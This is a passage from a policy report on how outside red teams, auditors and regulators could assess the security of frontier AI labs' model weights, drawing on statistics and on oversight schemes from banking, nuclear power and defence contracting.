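| 1 | 95% | 14 weeks |
| 5 | 45% | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 26% | 2.7 years |
| 59 | 5% | 16 years |
| 299 | 1% | 80 years |

Five failures would support the modest claim that a single such attack is more likely to fail than succeed, which is a fair reading of RAND's "probably". But a lab may face more than one attacker. If each attack has a 26% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attacks succeeds is 78%.

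Even these figures hold only if the campaigns are independent and the lab stays the same. A team that tries similar ideas each time learns less from its tenth campaign than from its first. That is one reason to change testers, which the Bank of England strongly encourages. If the lab rebuilds its network after the fifth campaign, the first five results come from testing the old network.

The figures also apply only to attackers as capable as the testers. Brundage and colleagues point out that a real state attacker might succeed where a realistic imitation failed. Ten failures by an OC3-strength team are therefore very little evidence that a lab has reached SL4. However, one successful theft by such a team is enough to show that a similar criminal group could do the same.

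Testers can learn more from the same effort by starting some attacks partway in. Suppose a thief must get through three layers, and the red team attacks each one separately ten times without success. Each layer could still fail up to 26% of the time. If the layers fail independently, an attack on all three would succeed at most 1.7% of the time, with at least 85% confidence. Thirty unsuccessful complete campaigns would only lower the limit to about 6% at the same confidence. But assessors need some complete campaigns too, because real layers often share a weakness. At the invented lab, the red team used the ordinary machine to avoid several controls at once.

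### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of a lab's safety and security. These levels measure how sure auditors can be of their findings, whereas RAND's measure how strong the defences are. An AAL-3 audit could therefore establish with great confidence that a lab is only at SL1.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
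|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of the model, selected documents, a few interviews | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Internal records, samples of logs, past incidents, interviews across the company | Problems in systems they didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
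| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; tampered monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditors mostly take the company's word for what they can't see. They spend much of their time testing how a model behaves, which reveals little about whether someone could steal it. At AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. The assessment of the invented lab would be roughly at this level, but with much more emphasis on trying to break in.

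AAL-2 auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they can look into anything that worries them, and they watch major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 is for situations where that isn't enough, such as checking that the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI. Auditors might pay rewards to whistleblowers and take computer hardware apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues note that such certainty is hard to reach, partly because somebody could carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

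The January 2026 paper "Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It suggests that AAL-2 would be practicable by the middle of 2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets during audits. Its estimates for the upper levels are much less certain, at early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 if serious investment began soon. It also describes its cost estimates as very uncertain, but a large frontier lab could afford AAL-2 even if the true cost were ten times higher.

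AAL-2 may be worth more for security than for some other subjects. A lab might want to hide a model's dangerous behaviour so that it can release the model, but it has its own reasons to find and fix a security flaw that would let thieves take the weights. It has less reason to tell customers about the flaw, so the greater risk is that it will pressure the auditors over what they publish.

### Lessons from other industries

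Several industries already use outside testers or inspectors to check security, at quite different intervals.

| Scheme | What happens | How often |
|---|---|---|
| CBEST, UK finance | Accredited companies attack live systems | No fixed interval |
| TIBER-EU and DORA, EU finance | TIBER-EU sets out a similar test; the DORA regulation makes such tests compulsory for selected firms | Normally at least every three years |
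| Mock attacks on US nuclear plants | A trained team attacks the site with simulated weapons | At least every three years |
| FedRAMP, US government cloud services | Providers scan for flaws and outside assessors inspect them | Scans traditionally monthly, inspections yearly |
| CMMC, US defence contractors | Outside or government assessors check companies that handle more sensitive information | Every three years, with a yearly declaration by the company |

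The banking tests show how common basic weaknesses are, even in a closely regulated industry. In 13 CBEST assessments covered by the 2025 review, the testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Each successful tactic is one step in an attack, not a full takeover of a bank. The testers exploited passwords that staff had saved in spreadsheets, missing updates, and help desks that didn't check who was calling. The firms also rated their own work on threat intelligence, and their scores exceeded their targets in every area. A lab that hires a red team should expect it to find many weaknesses the first time, and customers shouldn't take a long list of repairs as a sign that the lab is unusually careless.

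This kind of testing has spread well beyond the UK, and the G7 has published a guide for authorities considering it. But a fixed three-year interval would be too long for a fast-changing frontier lab. CBEST's more flexible triggers fit better, provided someone other than the lab can order a test.

US nuclear plants have to defend themselves against an attacking force that the regulator defines in advance. This makes a mock attack easier to judge, and RAND's attacker categories would do much the same at a lab. In 2004 the industry created a conflict of interest by hiring Wackenhut, a security company that guarded many of the plants, to supply the mock attackers. For the same reason, a lab's red team shouldn't belong to a company that helps run the lab's defences.

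Between mock attacks, the nuclear regulator relies on other information. Mitch and colleagues explain that plants must report events that could compromise security, and that inspectors concentrate on plants with recurring or serious problems. An AI regulator could use labs' incident reports in the same way if the law required labs to report thefts and near misses promptly.

FedRAMP's frequent scans come closest to what a fast-changing lab needs. They can reveal a missing update within weeks, whereas a yearly inspection might miss it for months. But the programme couldn't approve cloud companies fast enough, and some agencies used services that lacked its approval. Automated checks also depend on the quality of the scanner. Mitch and colleagues report that in the payment card industry, some scanners missed known flaws and businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates. A network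 scan also wouldn't have shown that researchers at the invented lab were avoiding the slow server.

The defence department's experience is the clearest argument against letting labs assess themselves. It used to accept contractors' own statements that they met its cybersecurity rules. In 2019, auditors found that a sample of contractors had not consistently put the required controls in place. Some let users log in with only a password. Under the revised CMMC programme, many contractors need an outside assessment to win contracts, while those with less sensitive information may still assess themselves. The cost of an outside assessment is a weak objection for the largest AI labs, though small companies complain about it.

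### Who pays and who chooses

In the simplest arrangement, the lab chooses and pays its assessor. This is quick, and the lab can pick people it trusts with its secrets. But an assessor who wants to be hired again may be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Arthur Andersen, which earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from advising it, before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

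A common safeguard is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from any single client, often to 10% or 15%. An assessor that worked only for frontier labs would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15%, and ten to reach 10%. There may not be enough labs for that, so assessors would also need work from other industries.

Brundage and colleagues discuss having assessments paid for by insurers, business customers, or a levy on the industry. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence of how well these arrangements work. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate results, but only for losses they cover. If a stolen model harmed people who had no claim on the lab's policy, the insurer might have little reason to prevent that harm. A levy avoids this problem but requires an organisation with the power to collect the money and appoint assessors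 fairly.

CBEST offers a compromise that labs could adopt sooner. The bank chooses and pays its testers, but they must come from accredited companies, and the regulator can demand every draft of their reports as well as the final version. A bank that persuaded its testers to soften a finding would risk the regulator seeing the change. For labs, this would work only if a public body had the authority to see the drafts and the expertise to understand them.

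### Finding enough qualified people

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Many more people know how to test ordinary company networks, but few of them also know how a lab trains, stores and runs a model. A lead assessor could hire specialists from both groups for different parts of the job, as long as one organisation remains responsible for the whole result.

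An assessment programme would need fairly few people because there are so few frontier labs. If 15 people spent 34 weeks a year on each of six labs, the work would take about 65 full-time staff. It would be harder to find people skilled enough to imitate OC3 attackers, and labs compete for the same experts. If a government made yearly assessments compulsory before enough experts were available, it might get many quick, shallow ones.

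Many of the people best qualified to audit a lab have worked at one and still own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a lab from leading its audit, but would let former employees do narrow technical work if they disclosed their interests. They also worry that a small audit firm might refuse the riskiest jobs because a lab could sue over a bad result. Legal protection for honest work would help, but too much of it could leave nobody liable when a careless audit contributed to a disaster.

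### Keeping the assessor from becoming a target

An assessor's notes would be useful to a thief. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study that drew on 39 experts, lists seven kinds of risk from giving outsiders access to models, including theft of the model, stolen logins and access that continues after the work has ended. The study deals with people who evaluate models. Security assessors could be more attractive targets because they also learn where the defences are weak.

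*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that assessors who work for several labs could unintentionally carry one lab's know-how to another. The paper suggests safeguards that other industries use, such as accounts that expire automatically, on-site reading rooms, escorts and background checks, and says these can probably keep the risk manageable.

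The best protection is to give assessors only what they need. The red team at the invented lab could test the defences with a dummy file instead of handling the real weights. Detailed findings could stay on the lab's own computers. CBEST gives each test a code name, and banks remove system names and network addresses from reports before sharing them with the regulator.

Dividing the work among several assessors would limit what any one of them could leak, but they could miss an attack route that combines weaknesses in different areas, so at least one person has to see the findings from every area. If a single firm assessed five labs, its records would show how to attack all five, and a capable state might make that firm one of its top targets. The firm would then need protection comparable to the labs' own.

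### How much to publish

Customers and the public need enough information to judge a rating, but an attacker could use a full report as a guide. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions, along with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. An independent arbitrator could settle disputes over what to leave out.

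The Bank of England publishes less about individual firms. It pools the findings of many tests so that the whole industry can learn from them without knowing which bank had which weakness. This would work less well for AI, because readers might easily guess which of five or six labs a finding described. Pooled findings would also give customers no way to compare labs.

Some American regulators go much further. The health department lists large leaks of patient data on a public website known as the "wall of shame", and the nuclear regulator publishes its enforcement actions. Publicity can push companies to improve, but a lab that expected immediate embarrassment might keep the assessment as narrow as possible. A sensible compromise is to give the lab a short, fixed period for repairs and then publish the rating whether or not the repairs are finished. The summary can include the lab's failure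 to defend against insiders without describing the machine the red team used.

### Government agencies and internal auditors

Mitch and colleagues found that governments tend to lead security schemes when a failure could endanger the public or national security. Government rules can be stricter than an industry's own, but they can also become outdated. The US homeland security department did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade. But the electricity industry's own standards left out some recognised good practices.

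Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors overseen by a public-backed supervisor that could inspect their work and withdraw their accreditation. They note that government agencies struggle to match private salaries and keep technical experts. The case for direct government testing is strongest at SL4 and SL5, where few private teams could imitate the attackers. CMMC already divides assessments in a similar way, with private assessors checking many contractors and government assessors checking those with the most sensitive unclassified work. For AI labs, private firms could assess SL3, and government teams could join them for the higher levels. Any agency that takes part needs firm limits on what it may keep from the assessment.

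Internal auditors can fill the time between outside assessments. They work for the company but report to its board, so the managers whose work they check have less power over them. Gomez and colleagues think internal auditors could examine how a lab protects its weights, controls access and responds to incidents. Experienced IT auditors already have many of the skills for this, and their findings should stay valid longer than tests of a particular model's behaviour. The researchers also see advantages in having an in-house head of audit bring in outside specialists, since staff could handle the most sensitive information while the specialists provided some independence.

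Brundage and colleagues don't think internal audit alone is independent enough to convince outsiders. It can still catch problems much sooner than a yearly visit. At the invented lab, internal auditors could check every week that each copy of the weights was approved. The outside assessors could test the internal auditors by secretly arranging an unapproved copy of the dummy file and seeing how long the auditors take to find it.
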